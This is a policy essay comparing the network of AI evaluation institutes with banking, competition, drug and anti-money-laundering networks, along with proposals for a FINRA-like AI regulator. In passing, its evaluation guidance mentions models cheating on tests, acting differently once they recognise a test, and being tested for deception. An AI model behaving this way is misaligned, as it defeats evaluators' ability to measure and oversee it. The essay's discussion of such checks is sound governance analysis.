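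Staff can also check on members regularly. The FSB can run one peer review after another because its secretariat supports them. But the ICN's two main merger surveys were nine years apart, with a smaller study by a project group in between. Anderson and Culliford recommended a survey every three to five years. In 2025 Marvan was still proposing an "informal mechanism" for tracking national reforms.

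A secretariat is perhaps most useful when a leading member loses interest. The two American agencies appear six times in the ICN's list of roles for 2024/25, but only twice in the next year's list. Part of the drop is due to projects finishing and terms expiring, but the network can't count on the same agencies every year.

So far, other agencies have usually taken over. The US Federal Trade Commission founded a group for agencies' technology specialists in 2023, and the British authority was chairing it by 2025. Eleven agencies now lead the group's four subgroups. But less popular work can stop. The ICN planned a webinar for March 2025 on applying its guidance on dominant companies, then postponed it indefinitely.

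Permanent staff can't replace committed members either. The Nuclear Energy Agency's secretariat kept the joint review programme for reactor designs going after the American, French and British regulators had left, but the programme was very different by then.

Doing without a secretariat has advantages. The officials who write the ICN's guidance also use it in their own cases, so they have little reason to produce reports that nobody needs. The steering group can close a working group without making anyone redundant. Governments have no large budget to fight over, and a new agency can join any project without paying a fee.

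The merger practices suggest that this is enough when a recommendation saves work for most agencies and domestic businesses also want it. The ICN hasn't shown that it could uphold a rule that members would profit from breaking. The Basel Committee struggles to uphold such rules even with permanent staff and published grades.

The AI institutes' network also relies on one member to coordinate it, which is probably enough for writing and sharing guidance on evaluations. If the institutes want to check one another's methods every year, or exchange companies' confidential results, they will need at least a few people working mainly on keeping records and chasing late replies. Officials on loan from several institutes could do this without a treaty or a new organisation.

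## States that apply the rules without a seat

Almost any competition agency can join the ICN and help write its recommendations. The Basel Committee had no more than 13 member countries before 2009, but according to Barr and Miller, over 100 other countries adopted its 1988 capital accord without having had any part in writing it.

### How far the rules have spread

The Bank for International Settlements helps supervisors apply international standards through its Financial Stability Institute, which also surveys countries outside the Basel Committee about the rules they use. In an early survey that Barr and Miller cite, 88 of 107 countries outside the Group of Ten intended to adopt Basel II. By 2015, 90 of 100 non-members had adopted at least part of Basel II or were preparing to, according to VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018).

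Jurisdictions that prepare to adopt the rules may not adopt all of them. In *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, Jones and Zeitz (2019) found that 71 of 100 jurisdictions had adopted at least one of Basel II's ten components by 2015. The average was between three and four components, and regulators tended to choose the simpler ones.

Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, sorted 100 non-members by the capital rules they applied in 2018.

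| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Asia | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | **30** | **10** | **60** |

The total for Basel III is a little misleading because 23 of the European jurisdictions follow EU law. Without them, the total is 37 out of 77. Countries could also count toward the total without adopting the whole package. Only 16 of the 100 had the leverage ratio, for example, and 97 had adjusted the capital rules for at least some of their banks, sometimes by making them stricter.

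For medicines, the ICH has 43 observers, which can attend meetings but not vote. Their number is a rougher guide to how many countries apply the guidelines without a vote, because some observers are regional groups of regulators. But a regulator has to apply some of the guidelines before it can join the ICH.

### Why outsiders adopt

By the end of September 2026, a quarter of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had not published all their rules for the final Basel III package. Countries outside the committee never promised to adopt its standards, and the committee doesn't grade their compliance. Many of their banks are small and lend only domestically.

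*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) uses eleven case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America to explain why some countries adopt the standards anyway. Reputation and competition are major reasons. In Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, politicians who wanted to create financial centres promoted Basel II and III to impress foreign investors, who may know very little about a bank in Kigali but will recognise the name of the standard.

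Banks that want to expand abroad can also push for adoption, because foreign supervisors are more likely to admit banks whose home rules they trust. Large Nigerian banks did this, although others in Nigeria feared that a quick change would endanger weaker local banks. In a survey for the World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021), some countries said they applied the full standards or stricter ones to help their banks keep the accounts with large foreign banks that they need to send payments abroad.

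Regulators have their own reasons for applying the rules. Vietnam's regulators wanted a "common language" with the home supervisors of foreign banks entering the country. Officials in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, a group of eight mostly French-speaking countries, planned an ambitious adoption of Basel II and III with encouragement from other regulators and the IMF. The region's banks did little business abroad and showed little enthusiasm for the plan.

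The international lenders' advice has been inconsistent. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the FSB told countries with limited supervisory capacity to get the basic principles of supervision right before attempting the advanced capital standards. But *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) found that the lenders' assessors warned some countries against hurrying and encouraged others to go ahead.

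Ethiopia faced few of these pressures. It had no foreign banks, and its government wanted to direct credit towards industry, so nobody powerful campaigned for Basel II or III. In Bolivia, regulators admired Basel III, but the finance ministry cared more about domestic development and added interest rate caps and lending targets to the draft law. Pakistan adopted much more of the Basel standards because its politicians, regulators and banks had all become interested in foreign markets.

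Jones and Zeitz also tested statistically whether foreign links matter. For each country, they calculated a weighted average of how much of Basel II its foreign contacts had adopted, and checked whether this predicted the country's own adoption. If a country's banks have two subsidiaries in a country that has adopted eight components and one in a country that has adopted two, the average is (2 × 8 + 1 × 2)/3 = 6. If foreign links matter, a country with an average of 6 should adopt more than a similar one with an average of 3.

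The study found this pattern for the countries where a regulator's own banks operated and for the regulators it met in international networks. The evidence was weaker for competitors for investment and for the home countries of foreign banks. The results held after the study controlled for IMF influence and other economic ties.

One of their examples is less convincing. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks, and Colombia had adopted six components while Madagascar had adopted one. Colombia's banks came from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of Madagascar's came from Mauritius and Mali, which had adopted much less than those four countries. But Colombia is also much richer than Madagascar, and the example is about foreign banks entering a country, where the statistical evidence is weaker.

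### Rules that don't fit

The complexity of the Basel III rules takes money and staff from poorer countries. A supervisor has to train people to understand the new calculations, and banks can then hire those people away at higher salaries. The supervisor also has less time for basic inspections. The strictness of the rules is usually not a problem, since Beck and his co-authors note that most of these countries already require more capital than Basel III does.

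The rules can also depend on things that a country may not have, such as widespread credit ratings. Under Basel II's standardized approach, a $1 million loan to a company with a top credit rating has a risk weight of 20% and requires $16,000 of capital. The same loan to an unrated company generally has a weight of 100% and requires $80,000. In a country where agencies rate only the largest companies, a medium-sized firm can't get the lower weight, however reliable it is. This gives banks a reason to lend to big companies instead of the small ones that may need credit more. It is harder to say how much lending this has diverted.

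Much of Basel III concerns risks, such as losses on derivatives, that hardly exist in some of these countries. A sudden fall in the price of copper or oil may threaten their banks much more, and the standards may not deal with it adequately.

A regulator can adapt the rules, as the Philippines did when it changed the risk weights for small and medium-sized companies. The EU made a similar concession, which was one reason the Basel Committee graded its capital rules materially non-compliant. The Philippines isn't a member, so the Committee didn't grade its rules. But adapting a standard takes expertise, and officials may have to explain to politicians why the result falls short of "global best practice".

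Partial adoption can also leave out safeguards. Hohl and colleagues found that 40 countries outside the committee applied Basel III and let banks use their own models to calculate risk. Of these, 24 had a floor under the results and another six had the leverage ratio. The remaining ten had neither safeguard to stop an overly optimistic model from reducing a bank's capital requirement.

### Adoption under threat: the Financial Action Task Force

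Nobody punishes a country for staying with Basel I, but the Financial Action Task Force, the network that sets standards against money laundering, is much less tolerant. In 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Israel, the Philippines and Russia, and it added eight more over the next year. Nearly all 23 were outsiders that had not helped write the standards. The task force removed the last of them, Myanmar, from the list in 2006.

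The task force now has two public lists. A country usually gets onto the "grey list" after assessors find serious weaknesses in its laws or how it enforces them. The country agrees to a plan with deadlines, and the task force takes the country off the list after checking on site that it has carried out the plan. The task force asks governments to make their banks take extra precautions with countries on the "black list", such as North Korea, or limit business with them. Members can also be put on the grey list, as South Africa was in 2023.

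A listing matters because banks everywhere read the lists. A bank in New York that handles payments for a grey-listed country has to spend more on checks and may decide the business isn't worth it. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that discourage investors, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect looks large.

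The political scientist Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listing also led countries to adopt laws against terrorist financing, largely because of market pressure. This is better evidence that countries passed laws than that crime fell. Listing can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the weak laws, such as families that depend on money from relatives abroad.

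The EU's poor grade for its capital rules was just as public, but banks kept doing business with Europe. A list puts much more pressure on a small country whose banks need foreign partners more than those partners need them.

### How the clubs opened

The 2008 financial crisis made it hard to defend leaving China and India off the committee that set rules for the world's banks. In 2009 the Basel Committee admitted Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, along with four richer financial centres in Asia and the Pacific. The new Financial Stability Board included large emerging economies from the start.

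China commented on drafts of Basel II as an outsider, then decided in 2004 to keep a version of the 1988 capital rule and adopt only the parts of Basel II on supervision and disclosure. After it joined the Basel Committee in 2009, it could object to a draft before the committee adopted it, but it also had to let other members review its rules.

The ICH later opened to other regulators. China's medicines regulator joined in June 2017 and won a seat on the management committee the following year. A company developing a drug for the Chinese market could then expect Chinese rules to move closer to those in Europe, Japan and the United States, and Chinese experts could help write the next guidelines.

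However, joining a committee doesn't give a regulator the staff to influence its drafts. Beck and his co-authors cite research suggesting that well-resourced regulators from rich countries still dominate debate in Basel. Low-income countries didn't get seats. They can speak through a consultative group attached to the Basel Committee, but few take part, and the group has little influence on the standards.

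The FSB set up six regional groups to bring its members together with non-members. Regulators who spoke to Beck and his co-authors gave the impression that these groups mostly discuss how to implement standards that others have already written. Observers at the ICH and affiliate members of the medical device regulators' forum can follow the work and contribute to some of it, but they can't vote. This kind of access is more useful to a small agency that mainly wants to learn than to one that thinks a rule is wrong.

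### Who can hold the rule-writers to account?

Critics of the Basel Committee argue that its unelected officials make law for people who can't remove them. Central bankers are independent by design. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself from interest on its securities, so Congress can't threaten to cut its budget. William Isaac, a former head of another American bank regulator, called Basel II a "runaway train". The charge is more serious for countries outside the committee, because not even their unelected officials took part in the negotiations.

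Barr and Miller defended the Basel Committee's process in 2006, long before Barr led the American attempt to write the final Basel III rules. They accepted that the committee had negotiated the 1988 accord in private, but for Basel II it published three rounds of proposals, received more than 600 comments and changed the text in response to some of them.

Barr and Miller also argued that each country's own rule-making gives people a second chance to object. The Basel Committee's 2001 proposal drew 259 comments, only one of them from a community group. When American regulators asked for views on the next draft in 2003, more than 25 of the 125 comments came from community organisations, many of them concerned about investment in poor neighbourhoods. The regulators also asked what position they should take in the negotiations, so the comments could still affect the international text. The later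 delays to Basel III in the United States support Barr and Miller's claim that national adoption is more than a formality, although delay may not be the effect they hoped for.

This is a good answer for Americans and Europeans, but a much weaker one for countries that apply the rules without a seat on the committee. In the 2001 consultation, developing countries complained that the draft was too complex for their supervisors. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, complained that it would hurt small German companies, and in 2002 the committee agreed to lower capital charges for small business loans. Developing countries got a simplified credit risk method, but by 2019 the committee had still not updated it for Basel III. Barr and Miller themselves found it ironic that the closed negotiations had produced a rule much of the world could use, while the open ones produced a rule too complicated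 for most poor countries.

Barr and Miller argue that outside standards can sometimes make a government more accountable to its own citizens. In South Korea, politically connected groups had blocked bank reform until the Asian financial crisis, when the IMF strengthened the reformers by making better supervision a condition of its loans. But Barr and Miller also found more than 30 letters in which governments promised the IMF, as part of a loan programme, that they would comply more closely with the Basel Committee's supervisory principles. They concede that a standard is hardly voluntary in such cases, and that developing countries could rightly demand seats on the committee.

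Gonzalez-Watty (2016), in *The Quest for Accountability in Transnational Regulatory Networks*, looks for accountability in public argument among experts. He found five disputes, including one over the complexity of Basel III, in which critics demanded an explanation and the banking community judged the answer. The critics had to use that community's technical language to have much effect. A professor of finance may be able to do this, but a small central bank with few specialists may struggle to be heard. Gonzalez-Watty also accepts that the process may lack legitimacy because no formal authority backs it.

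The AI institutes' network had ten founding members, including Kenya, so most countries that use its evaluation methods will probably have no say in writing them. Some might adopt a method to reassure investors even though they lack the staff to run it properly. The institutes could reduce this risk by testing a simpler version with a few non-member countries before agreeing on the full version, and by updating the two together.

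## The AI institutes' network today and the proposals to reshape it

In late 2026 the AI institutes' network still has its ten founding members. The UK coordinates it, and the members meet alongside machine-learning conferences that many AI researchers already attend, including NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025 and ICML in Seoul in July 2026. The UK government described the San Diego setting as a chance for deeper exchanges with academics and industry.

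When the members removed "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, they also focused their work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. They give different reasons for this. The British government wants people to trust AI enough to adopt it. The American institute, CAISI, takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. A common test method can serve both aims, so it was probably easier to agree on than a view of which models are dangerous.

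The members began by running tests together. Their third joint exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names participants from all ten members except the United States.

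In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The open questions included how flexible a reporting template should be and how much evaluators should disclose.

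Three institutes have since each written a paper on one of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them. Canada's argues for being open about aims and methods but withholding details such as test questions on biological weapons. France's advises evaluators with little money to work out first which decision the test will inform and which results would change it.

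### The first best-practice document

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first joint guidance in time for the Seoul meeting. Their *Best Practice* on automated evaluation of language models is a 20-page guide for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test other people's models. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of a model's capabilities.

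Suppose a company hires an evaluator to find out how well a model answers graduate-level biology questions. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly which ability it should measure, then looks for a suitable public test. If all the leading models already score close to 100%, the test can't distinguish between them. If the questions were in the model's training data, its score will be too high.

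The next step is *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting the prompt and other settings to bring out what the model can do. The network advises evaluators to split the questions into three separate sets for this step. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to see how the model responds and 146 to compare prompts, and keep the last 50 for the final score.

The split matters because trying many prompts inflates the best result. Suppose the evaluator instead tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the highest score. If the prompts are all equally good and the model has a 50% chance on each question, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

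√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points.

The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator would report about 63% for a model whose true score is 50%. Choosing the prompt using other questions removes this error, but a score from 50 questions still has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts that an evaluator with a very large set of questions can divide it differently.

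During the test, the evaluator should record all the model's inputs and outputs, as well as the exact model version and settings. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. The evaluator should also look for cheating, such as finding the answers online, and for signs that the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

All of this is sensible, and much of it would improve the evaluations that companies publish today. But the members left out most of the tests that a government worried about dangerous models would want.

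| Left out | What it would tell a government |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, such as breaking into a computer network |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether a user can get around the model's protections |
| Propensity tests | How likely the model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search |
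| Expert assessment | Whether the model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Interpretation of results | Whether a given score is a reason to worry |

The network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably run them first. Its members plan to agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents, so some of these gaps may close. The gap in the last row is the hardest to close. The 1988 Basel accord set both a way to calculate a bank's capital ratio and a minimum ratio. The AI institutes have agreed on part of a measurement method, for one kind of test, and have set no minimum.

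The guidance also relies heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of American practices for automated tests that NIST published early in 2026. The network refers readers to it for more detail at almost every stage. NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This looks like the export of American securities rules that Raustiala described, but other members contributed too. The guidance recommends British and Singaporean testing software and draws on British advice about elicitation. WENRA also started from existing standards, but the IAEA had already finished them. NIST AI 800-2 was still a first draft, and NIST can revise it without asking the network's other nine members.

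### Which mechanisms the network has started to use

| Mechanism | AI institutes' network in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agreeing a standard | Begun, for automated capability tests |
| Making it bind | No commitment by members to write it into national rules |
| Exchanging confidential evidence | No network-wide agreement announced |
| Industry | Takes part in discussions at meetings |
| Relying on each other's tests | No arrangement announced |
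| Joint review | Joint exercises to improve methods, not to decide whether a model is safe |
| Peer review | None announced |
| Organisation | One member coordinates |
| Outsiders | Can read and use the guidance; still ten members |

The AI institutes' network is therefore most similar to the International Competition Network. But competition agencies can apply that network's recommendations in their own cases, or ask their legislatures to amend existing merger laws to reflect them.

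The network would also find it hard to grade its members against the current guidance. Almost every instruction uses "should" where WENRA would have written "shall", and the members say they don't know which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first.

The European Union, for example, could give the guidance practical effect. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the network's *Best Practice* notes in a footnote. European officials could treat following the guidance as one way for a company to show that its evaluations meet this requirement. They could do so without the other members' permission and without binding them.

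### From treaty bodies to finance

Proposals for international AI institutions predate the network. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and help countries apply them, a body to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. The following year, Microsoft published *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, a volume of case studies whose subjects included three organisations that states founded by treaty: the International Civil Aviation Organization, the IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN.

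Hernández de Cos of the Bank for International Settlements has since proposed financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. The idea is attractive because bank supervisors wrote detailed common rules without a treaty, and governments have shown little sign of wanting a treaty for AI. The most prominent proposal of 2026 also draws on finance, but it is based on a domestic body.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

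The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the SEC, the American securities regulator, supervises it. Its rules have the force of law, and a broker can appeal a decision to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

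Thomas proposed such a body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He calls for a standards body that the United States would set up and the industry would mostly pay for. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

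Under the plan, the standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model scoring above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". At first, companies would voluntarily hand over these models for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

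This would fill the largest gap in the table above, at least in one country. A method that the AI institutes agreed on could become part of a test that companies have to pass. American market power would then spread the method abroad, as it did with bank capital standards, because foreign companies would have to pass the same test to sell in the United States.

Industry's role would be much like its role in the ICH. Companies would help to develop the first tests, and the body would later write secret ones that they couldn't train their models on. The second stage deserves the most attention because Hassabis runs one of the companies that would be tested. If the body never hired enough experts to write its own tests, it would still be assessing companies with tests they had helped to develop.

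Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost the body about $100 million a year, not including computing power. He doubts that Congress would let a government agency pay such salaries, which is his main practical reason for preferring a private body.

### Objections to the plan

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer. (Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.) They think trust in it would depend on its design, and they see five unsolved problems.

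| Problem | Why it matters | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay their own examiners, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before 2008 | No industry money for deciding what "safe" means; companies pay for shared testing tools |
| National security | Findings could be secret, and the body would be a target for spies | Separate levels of disclosure from the start |
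| Legitimacy | Allies may not accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards | Seats for allied governments and public interest groups |
| Access and talent | Companies now choose what evaluators see, one release at a time | Commitments over several years that tie funding to access |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and models change after testing | Certify a company's processes and keep monitoring, rather than certify a single score |

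The ICH had a similar problem with drug companies' money. For AI, Thomas proposes a different solution, a compulsory levy on companies that sell computing power. No AI developer could then threaten to withdraw its share. But the money would still come from the industry, so the levy wouldn't satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, who want neutral money where the body defines safety. They don't say who would supply it.

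The problem of legitimacy matters most for the AI institutes' network. If an American body writes the tests, the other nine members could end up following rules set by others, even though they have spent two years writing common methods with CAISI. Thomas would give foreign companies no vote, partly because their staff couldn't get American security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues propose seats for allied governments, which would be compatible with Thomas's restriction and would make the body more like the clubs that write banking rules.

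In the long run, Google would like each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. The EU and the United States took more than 20 years to reach this kind of mutual recognition for drug factory inspections, even though they had experienced inspectors and settled rules to compare.

There is also a constitutional difficulty. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that Congress generally can't give a private body power over unwilling companies unless public officials keep the final say. Loose supervision by those officials lets the body exercise public power without enough accountability, but close supervision causes the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

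The law professor Stavros Gadinis objects to the supervisor itself. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he notes that since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He would rather copy the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a private committee to write them, and it remained a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the board members who wrote the standards worked full-time and gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards.

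More than 140 jurisdictions now require these accounting standards. This model is closer to a regulators' network than FINRA is, because the standards are international and each country makes them binding through its own law. It is also slower, as the committee took 28 years to become independent of the accounting profession. The United States had pressed for that change but never adopted the standards for its own companies.

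### From a draft order to a pledge

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. The new regulator would answer to the SEC, according to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Technology leaders had complained about the government's improvised attempts to slow the release of certain models. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By September, Gadinis was describing a version that would report to a Treasury official.

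The accord the White House announced on 29 September was much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

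On 3 December the signatories agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. They have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). So the United States now has soft law for AI companies, with deadlines but no regulator to enforce them.

These auditors resemble the readers the AI institutes had in mind in July. Gadinis argues that auditors are of limited use without a written standard to check companies against. The network's guidance could help them judge whether a company ran its automated capability tests properly, but not whether it should have released the model.

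### Older networks take up AI themselves

Some older networks have started to address AI in the industries they already regulate. Besides its sound practices on AI, the Financial Stability Board warned about frontier models in 2026. The medical device regulators' forum, the IMDRF, published ten principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2025). One is that developers should keep training data separate from test data, for much the same reason that the AI institutes want evaluators to split their questions.

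The sound practices and the principles are soft law, but bank supervisors and device regulators can act on them. If the maker of a device that reads X-rays tested it on the images it learned from, a regulator can keep it off the market. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a model that the bank can't explain or control. These powers cover particular uses of AI, so neither regulator could stop a company from releasing the underlying model to everyone else.

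## Where the comparison with frontier AI evaluation fails

The older networks managed without a treaty because they had other advantages. For example, most of their members could already give orders to firms at home, and some had been through a crisis that no country could handle alone. AI institutes have some of these advantages in part and lack others completely.

### Legal power at home

A bank supervisor who agrees to a rule in Basel can usually act on it at home, whereas the UK AI Security Institute can only ask companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them do so, and that getting this power would take legislation.

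The EU is in a much stronger position. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the steps. The office can demand documents under Article 91. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using independent experts and, where necessary, the source code. Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

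The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. However, the unit that enforces these rules had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

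In the United States, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government early access to their most capable models. The order rules out any compulsory licence. But ten days later, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", which seems a fair description of how it worked last summer.

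The American government can stop a release when it wants to. But the order gives the main roles in the framework to the Treasury and two security agencies, not to CAISI, the institute that represents the United States in the network of AI institutes.

In defence of the comparison, some members of older networks also lacked powers at first. IOSCO let securities regulators that could not yet sign its memorandum commit to seeking the powers they lacked. When Canada made the joint audit of device makers compulsory, the audit became more useful to four other countries. The EU could do something similar for AI. Christoph suggests that other members of the network could build on the information the EU collects, if it is useful and in a form they can use. This condition is closer to being met than it was a year ago, though only one of the ten members has clear legal powers of its own.

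### A settled measure

Two bank supervisors who apply the same risk weights to the same accounts will calculate the same capital ratio, but AI evaluators have no similar assurance that their results will agree.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution to the network's series on evaluation, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 out of 100 questions correctly. The second looks better. But on other questions of the same kind, the first could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89%, and a similar calculation gives the second a range of about 79% to 92%. If each model gets *n* questions, a difference of four points is only larger than its margin of error when

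1.96 × √((0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13)/*n*) < 0.04,

which means *n* has to be more than about 610.

An evaluator can solve this problem by writing more questions, but other problems are harder. Tests become too easy as models improve, and published questions end up in training data, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones. The Canadian institute recommends keeping a large share of the questions secret, but then other evaluators can't fully repeat the test.

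The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose one institute spends a week testing whether a model can break into computer networks and finds that it succeeds at 20% of the tasks. A second institute spends a month building better tools for the model, which then succeeds at 60%. Neither institute has made a mistake, but the first has shown only that the model can do at least 20% of the tasks, which is of limited use to a government that wants to know the most the model can do.

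Governments don't agree on which models count as frontier models. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified benchmarks, while the EU's criteria are public, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who co-wrote the critique of a FINRA for AI, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that defining these models was the hardest part of the executive order to carry out.

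The measures used by regulators of banks and clinical trials were less settled than they look. Banks' own models gave very different risk weights for similar loans, and European inspectors of clinical trials recorded far more findings than American inspectors who examined the same parties. Regulators in both fields kept cooperating anyway. AI institutes can learn from one another's results if they also share the details of their methods. But a common pass mark would be premature, since a company could pass simply because an institute hadn't tested its model hard enough.

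### Frontier companies in many countries

Most founding members of the Basel Committee had international banks of their own and foreign banks operating on their territory, so each could expect to need help from the others before long. The German supervisor needed American help with German branches in New York, just as the Americans needed German help with theirs in Frankfurt.

Frontier AI companies are concentrated in two countries. The Center for American Progress lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, followed by other American companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, and Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so it counts as American here.)

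The network's ten members form 45 pairs, but only the nine pairs that include the United States connect the home government of a leading company with a host government. Members of the other 36 pairs can share methods and general findings, but neither is the home regulator of a leading company. If all ten members had leading companies, both sides of every pair would have something the other wanted.

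In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason an official gave Politico: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for testing. Britain could do little in response and had no comparable model to withhold.

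The US administration dropped its request after 17 days. Its representatives did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It is therefore hard to say whether the administration reversed course because it valued the British tests or because it wanted to end a quarrel with an ally.

A country without leading companies can still have some leverage over foreign ones. Finland bought its EPR from a French company, but the Finnish regulator could insist on a safer control system because it could refuse the licence. The EU has some of the same leverage over AI. Its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains.

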